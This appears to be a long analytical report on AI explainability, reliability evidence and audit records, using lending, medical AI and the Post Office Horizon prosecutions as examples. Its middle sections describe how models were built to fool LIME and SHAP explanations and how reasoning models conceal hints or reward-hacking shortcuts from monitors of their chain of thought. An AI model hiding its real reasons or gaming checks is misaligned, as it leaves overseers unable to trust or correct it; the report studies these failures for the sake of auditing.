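Evidence that a system is reliable applies to the conditions in which it was tested, and conditions change. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at a Michigan hospital system. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's own figures, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Further testing, rather than an explanation, exposed this problem, so the case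 is a reason to keep testing and to distrust evidence that is old or comes from elsewhere.

An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. If a system errs in 2% of cases for nine-tenths of the population and in 32% for the remaining tenth, its overall error rate is 5%. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying gender from photos were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Reporting error rates separately for each group solves much of this problem, provided that someone thinks of the right groups and has enough cases in each.

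A system can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Treating cost as a measure of need was a value judgment, and no test of how accurately the model predicted costs would have revealed it. A description of what the model predicted would have been enough to reveal it, without an explanation of how the model worked.

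Sometimes nobody can measure the errors. A lender rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, and a court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have skipped the hearing. If a lender's refusals are said to be 95% correct, we should therefore ask how anyone could know that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find important limitations in the research on how well risk assessment tools predict.

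Even good reliability evidence can't tell a person whether their own case may be one of the errors. If 5% of a lender's refusals are wrong, better statistics won't tell a refused applicant whether theirs is one of them. An explanation such as "We found no record that you repaid your 2022 loan" would, because an applicant who did repay it can produce the receipt.

### Human opacity

Defenders of opaque systems reply that people can't explain themselves properly either. John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a double standard. We accept people's explanations in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, even though those explanations are often mistaken, and Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind should be enough for a machine. London adds that a doctor's clinical judgment depends on associations that are just as hidden, and that an AI system is at least easier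 to test.

The reply works well against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's internal workings, but it is a weaker reason to give no explanation at all. Officials must give reasons for many decisions, and others can test those reasons against the file and the law even if the official actually decided on other grounds. People can also answer follow-up questions and lose their jobs for lying. Their mistakes vary too. If 200 loan officers each have a different blind spot, an applicant can try another branch, but a single model used by every branch will make the same mistake everywhere.

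### How much an explanation would have to help

An explainable system can match a more accurate opaque one if its explanations help reviewers correct enough errors. Suppose the opaque system errs in 5% of cases and the explainable one in 7%. (Rudin would question whether this gap exists, and for data in simple tables there may be none.) In 1,000 cases, the opaque system makes 50 errors and the explainable one makes 70. If reviewers use the explanations to correct 20 of those 70, or about 29%, both systems end up with 50 errors.

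This assumes that reviewers never turn a correct result into a wrong one. Let c be the share of errors they correct and s the share of correct results they spoil. The systems tie when

0.07 × (1 − c) + 0.93 × s = 0.05.

The explainable system gets 930 cases right, so even a small rate of spoiling is expensive:

| Correct results spoiled | Errors that reviewers must correct to tie |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 70 (29%) |
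| 1% | 29 of 70 (42%) |
| 2% | 39 of 70 (55%) |
| 5% | 67 of 70 (95%) |

If reviewers spoil more than about 5.4% of correct results, they can't reach a tie even by catching every error.

Reviewers may also catch some of the opaque system's errors without an explanation, for example because a result looks odd. If they correct 5 of its 50 errors, the explainable system has to get down to 45, and the share of its errors that reviewers must catch rises from 29% to 36%. The comparison therefore depends on how many more errors people catch because of the explanation. The calculation also counts every error equally, but a hospital might accept ten unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer.

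### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The best-known medical test of this is still Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study of biased AI recommendations. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when its predictions came with explanations, which were images highlighting the areas behind each prediction.

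Some clinicians instead saw a model deliberately biased to, for example, report pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, even though the areas the explanations highlighted often had nothing to do with the diagnosis. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, explanations recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. That isn't quite the same measure as the two errors in seven, but it suggests that threshold would be hard to reach.

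The experiment tested one kind of explanation, and newer work compares several. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI system's prediction, and the rest saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations that listed the most important features, the kind researchers study most, did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations did, although participants found them harder to understand. The gain seems to have come largely from people accepting the system's advice when it was right, rather than from catching its errors.

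Fluent explanations from a language model may not help either. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave people recommendations from a simple model that predicted incomes with 76% accuracy and reoffending with 62%. They then asked GPT-4 to say how each fact about a person might have led to the recommendation. They told GPT-4 to support whatever the model had predicted, but gave it no access to the model's reasoning. Showing people these comments, all at once or one at a time, did not significantly improve their decisions.

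Li and colleagues then built a program that learned from past participants how each comment tended to affect people, and used this to choose which comments to show. It showed fewer comments, and accuracy rose significantly compared with other ways of presenting them. People also followed the model less often when it was wrong. So explanations can reduce overreliance, but here the improvement came from selecting which comments people saw, and those comments were still guesses about the model's reasons.

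*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, found that fairness explanations made decisions fairer. This matters for the debate because decisions can become fairer without becoming more accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also disputes the pessimism of Babic and colleagues, arguing that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. The small gain with Jabbour's normal model is consistent with this, but the results with the biased model are a reason not to count on such a gain when the AI is wrong.

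The most important factor seems to be whether an explanation makes checking the AI's answer easier than redoing the task. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They relied on wrong answers less when the maze was hard and the explanation made errors easy to spot. A loan officer who reads "no record of repayment on page 9" can check the claim by looking at that page. A highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the clinician still has to decide what the patch means.

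### What the public prefers

Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in seven studies about the interpretability of AI systems. Participants valued interpretability across many uses, and rated it more important when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. But when interpretability meant giving up accuracy, they preferred accuracy, especially in those same situations.

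Two British citizens' juries gave a more varied answer. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) brought together two groups of 18 people for five days each. The jurors heard from experts and chose among three systems that ranged from less accurate but explained to highly accurate but unexplained. They favored accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. They said explanations could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias.

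The jurors' reasons help explain the difference. Someone having a stroke needs the right treatment within hours and can do little with an explanation of the scan, whereas a rejected job applicant can use the reasons in the next application. Stakes alone don't account for the difference, since a prison sentence is as serious as most illnesses.

Public opinion also conflicts with the exception that Babic and colleagues make for dialysis machines, where they would accept lower accuracy for the sake of openness because treatment is scarce. Nussberger's participants and the juries leaned toward accuracy. The public may be wrong, since most people in these studies could imagine benefiting from a better match, and fewer may have pictured themselves as the patient passed over under a rule nobody can explain.

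Some people reject the trade altogether. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one respondent would never rely on AI in a legal dispute because it isn't always reliable. Another warned against blind reliance but thought AI could point out things people had overlooked.

### More trust and fewer appeals

Explanations reliably change how people feel. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that interactive explanations increased users' confidence and that clear, relevant explanations did the most to build trust.

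A larger experiment shows why this might be a problem. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes research at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

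| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court can reasonably want people to feel respected. Many appeals are also hopeless, and people who understand a correct ruling may save money and avoid distress by accepting it.

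But unless an explanation helped people tell wrong rulings from right ones, it would discourage appeals against both equally, and the reported results don't show that it helped. The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment on mistaken credit refusals found that some explanations made people less likely to challenge an error. By O'Neill's standard, higher trust is an improvement only where the court deserves it. The reported results also come from people imagining a ruling, and someone facing eviction or prison may react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK research, found no study of what happened to individuals after AI helped to handle their legal problem.

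### The Post Office's computer evidence

The prosecution of British subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, shows what can happen when courts assume that a system is reliable without checking. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, a non-AI system supplied by Fujitsu, to keep each branch's accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. Over roughly 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar crimes in cases that involved Horizon data.

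Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there is some evidence that it wasn't. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable.

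Subpostmasters were at a disadvantage because they could see only their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead, and she went to prison while pregnant. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and many others.

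Horizon probably got most accounts right, which is why a general claim of reliability was so misleading. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, and the software invents a shortfall in one account out of 5,000. Then 99.98% of accounts are free of this fault, but the software still produces about 29 false shortfalls a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another 30, roughly half of the shortfalls are false. Prosecutors choose their cases from the accounts with shortfalls, where this error is far more common than in accounts overall.

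The Horizon defendants needed the transaction records for their branch and the list of known bugs, because an explanation of how the system worked would not have cleared anyone. An honest account of the records or the bugs would also have been better evidence of Horizon's reliability than the presumption that it worked. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, has proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first have to disclose the system's known errors, security failures and audits.

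Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, but the statute did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it for criminal cases. The earlier rule was repealed because courts can't hold a hearing on the software behind every text message and breath test, and any new rule has to deal with the same problem.

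### When reliability evidence is enough

Reliability evidence can reasonably take the place of an individual explanation under five conditions:

- The system predicts what people actually care about, and there is no serious dispute about that choice.
- The tests used cases and staff like those in real use, and monitoring continues as conditions change.
- The error rates are acceptable for each group that the system affects, not only on average.
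- Someone independent can check the results, including the failures. (Cryptography may let a lender prove a test result without revealing its model.)
- A person who suspects a mistake in their own case has another way to find out and get it corrected.

A well-tested tool for finding tumors can meet all five conditions. Doctors and patients agree on what counts as a tumor, a trial can measure how often radiologists miss one with the tool's help, and a biopsy or a second reading can settle a doubtful case. The dialysis system fails the first, because even a perfect prediction of kidney damage doesn't determine who should get the machine. Horizon failed at least the last two, since outsiders could not see its faults and subpostmasters had no independent way to prove that the money had never been missing.

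The lender's scoring model might pass the first three, although the lender would have to approve some applicants below its cutoff to learn how many of them repay. The model fails the last one unless refused applicants can see the data behind their score and have someone reconsider it. The language model's summary does worse. Staff could compare a random sample of summaries with the full files to measure how often they leave out something important. But even if only one in a hundred did, the applicant whose summary left out a loan would still need to see it.

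## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true

An applicant who asks why their score was 560 should get an answer that is true of the model that produced it. Suppose the software firm's model uses only two facts about each applicant, income and debt, both in thousands:

score = 400 + 5 × income − 3 × debt.

The applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 30, so the score is 400 + 250 − 90 = 560.

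### A model simple enough to read

With a formula like this, the lender needs no separate explanation method. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the formula is both the model and the explanation, so the two can't differ. This is the main reason to use the readable models that Rudin favors, and a deployer should consider one before anything more elaborate.

Readable models become harder to follow as they grow. Górski points out that even logistic regression, a standard simple model, takes some mathematical training to understand. He also cites research in which banks tended to choose simple models that were accurate enough, but used the models' readability mainly to improve them rather than to inform customers.

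A weight also describes how the formula calculates a score, which may not reflect what causes people to repay. Each extra thousand in income adds five points, but that doesn't prove that a raise makes someone more likely to repay. High earners may repay more often because they tend to have more secure jobs.

### Counterfactual explanations

To reach the usual cutoff of 600, the applicant needs 40 more points. They could get them by raising income by 8, cutting debt by about 13.3, or raising income by 5 and cutting debt by 5. If nobody can read the model, software can search for a similar imaginary applicant who gets the other result. The lender can check that an extra 8 in income is enough by entering an income of 58 and confirming that the score is 600.

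So a counterfactual explanation is easy to verify, but it can still be bad advice. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) note in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that counterfactual methods depend on how they measure the size of a change and which facts they assume can change independently. Suppose the applicant sells a delivery van to pay off 14 of the debt and loses 10 of income as a result. The new score is 400 + 200 − 48 = 552, lower than before.

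Repeated searches can also give different answers. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a program that looks for several varied counterfactuals, their lowest mark for stability. Its answers may all be true, but two applicants with identical files could get different advice.

Górski gives the example of an applicant who would have been approved if they were 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, so a lender might filter out that explanation and suggest canceling a credit card instead. But the explanation about age would be much more useful to someone bringing an age discrimination claim.

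### Feature attribution

Attribution methods divide a score among the facts behind it. The best known is SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average score of a comparison group, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The result can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the contribution of fact j, which in slightly simpler notation is

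φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of facts, the sum covers every set S of the other facts, and v(S) is a person's expected score when only the facts in S are known.

Suppose income and debt are unrelated, and the average applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and therefore a score of 640. Taking this applicant's income into account lowers the expected score to 590, and then taking the debt into account lowers it to 560. The order makes no difference in such a simple formula, so income contributed −50 and debt −30.

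These figures depend heavily on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Average income and debt | Average score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 and 20 | 640 | −50 | −30 |
| Applicants from the same town | 45 and 10 | 595 | +25 | −60 |

"Your income was the main thing that lowered your score" and "Your income raised your score" are both correct, but the applicant can't interpret either statement without knowing who they are being compared with. The applicant also can't learn from an attribution what to change, since a contribution of −50 from income doesn't mean that they must raise their income, or anything else, by 50.

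Forty facts can be combined into more than a trillion sets, so for most complex models the software has to estimate the values. Sovrano and colleagues warn that these estimates can make SHAP less faithful.

LIME, another common method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. On the lender's model, it would recover the weights 5 and −3.

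LIME can fail on a model with sudden jumps. Suppose the model also deducted 50 points from anyone with a debt above 35. If LIME varied the debt by only 2 or 3, it would miss the deduction. If it varied the debt by 10, it would blend the deduction into a steeper slope and overstate the effect of a small increase. LIME also generates the altered copies at random, so the explanation can change from one run to the next.

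### Attributions that hide discrimination

A dishonest developer can build a model that fools these methods. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but had innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods test a model on altered copies of real people's records, and many of these copies combine facts in unrealistic ways. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognize them. Their models discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged a copy, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

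Popoola and Sheppard also describe "fairwashing", which Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues formalized in 2019. In fairwashing, the developer leaves the discriminatory model unchanged and offers a second, fairer-looking model as an explanation of the first.

A model can also treat groups differently without giving them different scores. Suppose the lender used the original formula for group A and this one for group B:

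score = 400 + 3.8 × income − 1 × debt.

Two applicants who each have an income of 50 and a debt of 30 would both score 560. But the one in group A could reach 600 by paying off 13.3 of debt, while the one in group B couldn't reach it even by paying off all 30. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias. An auditor who compared only the applicants' scores would not detect it.

They also argue that methods applied to a finished model from outside can never certify that its reasoning is fair. This is a good reason not to treat a SHAP chart that shows no problem as proof of fairness, but a chart that does show a problem still deserves attention. An auditor with access to the live model can make this kind of concealment harder by testing the model on real files with only one fact changed.

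### From the score to the refusal

None of these accounts of the 560 explains the refusal, because the officer could have approved the application at that score. An extra 8 in income would have taken the applicant to the usual cutoff, but a summary that included the repaid loan might have led to approval without the extra income. No analysis of the scoring formula could reveal this. An applicant who heard only about income and debt might spend two years paying down debt when a one-sentence correction would have been enough.

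The lender therefore also has to find out why the language model omitted the loan. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the lender might look there first.

### A language model's written reasoning

Researchers call this text a chain of thought. In the lender's case, it might include the sentence "The instructions ask for current debts, so I will leave out the loan from 2022." The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and the reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like the explanation the lender wants.

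In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that reasoning is faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and the steps don't omit an important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, although they accept that a model can reason badly.

In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit. In other cases, a model wrote the wrong length for one side of a triangle and later used the right length without comment, so someone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer.

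Researchers measure how often a model's reasoning omits a cause by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. They ask the question with and without the hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

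*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of the affected cases for the worst model, Seed-1.6-Flash, and in 89.9% for the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models mentioned some hints less often than others, and the average was 53.9% when the hint was someone else's opinion about the answer. A note in the applicant's file such as "Branch manager leaning toward refusal" could plausibly have a similar effect on a summary.

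A lender that keeps only the model's finished summary, rather than its reasoning as well, probably loses much of the evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that words connected with the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. These figures are approximate because the count used simple keyword matching.

Written reasoning can also make a failure look like caution. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source when that was their task. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet departed from the source after reasoning that it was misinformation. A reviewer who read this reasoning without the original instructions might think the model had behaved responsibly. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful.

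A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithful reasoning and correct answers. It also found that answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was more uncertain about them, so a summary that changes a lot between runs is more suspect.

These tests have limits. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Still, many developers rely on written reasoning without checking it. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% depended on the reasoning being a true account of how a model worked. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

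They recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, which seems right. If the summarizer's reasoning mentions the instruction about current debts, the lender has a good lead to test. But if the reasoning omits the manager's note, the lender has learned very little about whether the note mattered.

#### When training changes what the model writes

Developers can make this evidence worse by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high grade without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

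Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Language about shortcuts fell by 61% while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

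This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. A lender that fine-tunes its own summarizer should therefore avoid penalizing the content of the model's reasoning, even if some of it is embarrassing.

Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

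### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. This can show how a model reached an answer even when its own explanation is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it added the numbers, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

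Such findings take a lot of expert work, and more automatic tools have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. One breaks activations into features that people can label, one describes activations in plain language, and one answers questions about them. An AI agent predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions.

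The outputs usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behavior, but rarely connected them. Only 0.6% of the relevant cases from the tool that writes descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other. The agent had to guess at causes from what appeared together, as a reviewer must with a log of events.

The researchers allowed only tools that read activations. A stronger method is to change an activation and see whether the answer changes, which gives direct evidence of a cause. As with probes, a lender that rents its language model usually lacks the access that either approach needs.

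### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The simplest test is to change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma, a Google model, gave the wrong range of results for a short piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and these names were the suspected cause because they suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

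The lender could test its summarizer the same way. If the omission seems to come from the instruction to list current debts, staff could change it to "current and past debts" and generate 30 summaries with each version. This kind of investigation is fairly cheap. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent run 5 to 15 such experiments for each behavior, at a total cost of about $1 to $2.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a way to apply the test to written reasoning. Researchers change the factors in the prompt that were decisive according to the reasoning, then check whether the model behaves as the reasoning implied. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead alters the reasoning itself, inserting errors into a chain of thought to see whether they affect the answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps.

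Passing such a test shows that a factor mattered, but not that it was the only one. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues do not treat their explanations as the full truth and rely on the measured results of each edit. A failed test is also inconclusive if a second factor was enough to produce the same output on its own.

A second test is to compare the results of different methods. On the lender's formula, LIME and SHAP should both show that more debt lowers the score, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. But the methods often measure different things, as the weight of −3 and the contribution of −30 do. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. Slack and colleagues, for example, fooled both LIME and SHAP with the same trick.

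The third test is to plant a known cause, as in the hint experiments. The firm could make a copy of its scoring model that deducts 50 points from applicants in one postal district, then check whether its explanation method finds the deduction. A method that misses an effect this large shouldn't be used to look for smaller ones.

But success with planted causes may not carry over to real ones. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had all helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had trained into models. They also cite a method for making models explain themselves that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on more ordinary questions. So the lender should use planted causes to rule out bad methods, and still test each important explanation by changing the factor it names.

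### Comparing the methods with the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues asked which methods best fit the explanation duties in the EU AI Act. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and simplicity, then weighted the scores by how strongly they thought each article required the property. SHAP ranked first for all three sets of duties they examined: technical documentation; instructions and human oversight; and explanations to the people affected.

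For the last of these, Article 86, their marks and formula give the following results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The overall scores are less exact than their decimals suggest. ChatGPT drafted the marks behind them, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. They checked that modest changes to the legal weights didn't alter the rankings, but the marks are more doubtful than the weights. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with Slack and colleagues' attack. Lowering that mark to 1 would reduce SHAP's overall score to 0.73, which would still be the highest.

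A larger problem is that none of these methods describes what an officer did with a score, and Article 86 also concerns the AI system's role in the decision. The researchers say that a high result does not prove compliance. They also left out models that people can read directly, which may be the best option for a lender that considers only a few facts.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and two colleagues reviewed a wider range of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The main gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how far to trust a particular explanation. Their conclusion is more cautious than a ranking with SHAP at the top, and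 it better fits the evidence on attacks and instability.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks the search for better technical explanations is largely a distraction for consumers, because weights and attribution charts don't help a refused applicant decide what to do. A statement that the lender used AI doesn't help either. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret text highlighted by an explanation method. A lender that sends such material may formally comply with the law without helping anyone.

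Górski's alternative builds on his comparison of lenders with courts. Polish judges often follow expert witnesses, but a judge can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided it. Górski expects the same of a bank that gets a score from a model. The bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connect them in an argument that the applicant or a supervisor can examine.

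For the refused loan, the explanation might read: "Our policy allows us to refuse applications with a score below 600. Yours was 560, based on an income of 50,000 and debts of 30,000. An officer looked for evidence that you had repaid earlier loans and found none." This is much more useful than a list of SHAP values because the applicant can see the mistake in the last sentence and send a receipt.

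The best reply is that a justification can be valid and still hide the real reason. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two neighborhoods have similar finances and scores between 550 and 599, and officers approve 60 from one neighborhood and 30 from the other. Every refusal letter can correctly cite the policy without revealing the pattern. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, which may produce plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias from their training data.

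The reply applies especially to Górski's suggestion that language models could eventually write the justifications. Given the policy and a score of 560, a model could write a persuasive defense of the refusal whatever the officer's reason had been. Górski recognizes that such models invent facts, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules based on expert knowledge. Those rules could detect a misstatement of the policy in a letter, but they couldn't establish whether "no evidence of repayment" was the officer's actual reason.

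Górski wants the legal right to cover both technical explanation and justification. He objects mainly to giving consumers the technical part alone, so he is less opposed to explanation than his title suggests. The example letter shows why consumers need both. Its last sentence helps the applicant only if the officer looked for evidence of repayment. If the officer read only the summary, the letter should say so, and the lender can check this statement against its record of which documents the officer opened.

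## Keeping explanations and records for audit

A refusal letter may say that an officer looked for evidence of repayment and found none. An auditor can check that claim a year later only if the lender still has the file, the summary and a record of what the officer opened. The lender therefore has to decide whether to explain every refusal or only those that applicants ask about, whether to write explanations at the time or reconstruct them later, and whether to store finished explanations or the models and data that could produce them.

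### What to write down and when

Explaining refusals only on request takes much less staff time than explaining all of them. If 3% of 20,000 refused applicants asked and each answer took ten minutes, staff would spend 100 hours a year on explanations instead of about 3,300. But the people who ask tend to be those who already suspect a mistake or have time to pursue one, so the lender can learn little from their cases about the other applicants.

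Some parts of a decision are also easier to reconstruct later than others. A scoring formula always gives the same score for the same data, so the lender can store the formula and the data and explain the 560 whenever someone asks. The officer's reason exists only in memory, so the officer has to write it down before closing the case. Writing one sentence might take 30 seconds, which adds up to about 170 hours a year for all 20,000 refusals.

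A reasonable compromise is to save the inputs, the outputs and the officer's sentence for every refusal, and to write a full explanation only when an applicant, auditor or court asks for one. Storage is not much of an obstacle, since 20,000 applications at two megabytes each take up 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

### Why reconstruction fails

The lender should save the summary itself, word for word, because it may be unable to reproduce it later. A lender that rents a language model can't rerun the version that wrote the summary once the host has retired it. Even if that version is still available, it may give a different answer. Suppose the lender lost the original summary and generates 20 new ones from the same file, of which 13 leave out the repaid loan and 7 mention it. The lender would know that the model often omits the loan, but not whether the summary the officer read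 did so. Setting the model's randomness to zero may not help. In 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The number of other requests the server was handling changed the order of its arithmetic, and the resulting tiny rounding differences eventually changed a word.

The data around the model changes too. A search tool may retrieve different pages after an update, and reproducing a SHAP explanation requires the comparison group as it stood on the day of the decision.

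An officer who explains a refusal after a complaint knows which reason would look best, and this may distort their memory of the case. A note written on the day of the decision can also be wrong, but the officer wrote it without knowing whether the case would be disputed.

### The case for records that nobody reads

The main reason to keep these records, even though most will go unread, is that some errors show up only across many cases. Suppose the summarizer leaves out a repaid loan in 1% of refused applications, or 200 a year. If the lender has 40 officers, each sees about five of these files among 500 and is unlikely to notice. Perhaps two applicants complain, and the lender treats each complaint as an isolated mistake. If it has kept the files and summaries, it can check all 20,000 summaries against the files and find the other 198 applicants affected.

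The other argument is that nobody can assign responsibility without evidence. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), a paper from an Egyptian digital rights group, argues that control over records determines who can turn a sense of unfair treatment into a claim that someone can examine. One of its examples is iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants. According to the commission, one applicant reapplied with a more recent birth date and got an interview. Her experiment was good evidence about her own case, but it could not have identified the other rejected applicants.

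Both arguments support keeping records more strongly than keeping explanations. The lender can find the missing loans just by comparing summaries with files. Stored explanations are useful when the error is in the reasons. If 900 refusals cite a short employment history, for example, staff can check how many of those applicants had held the same job for ten years.

### Checking a random sample

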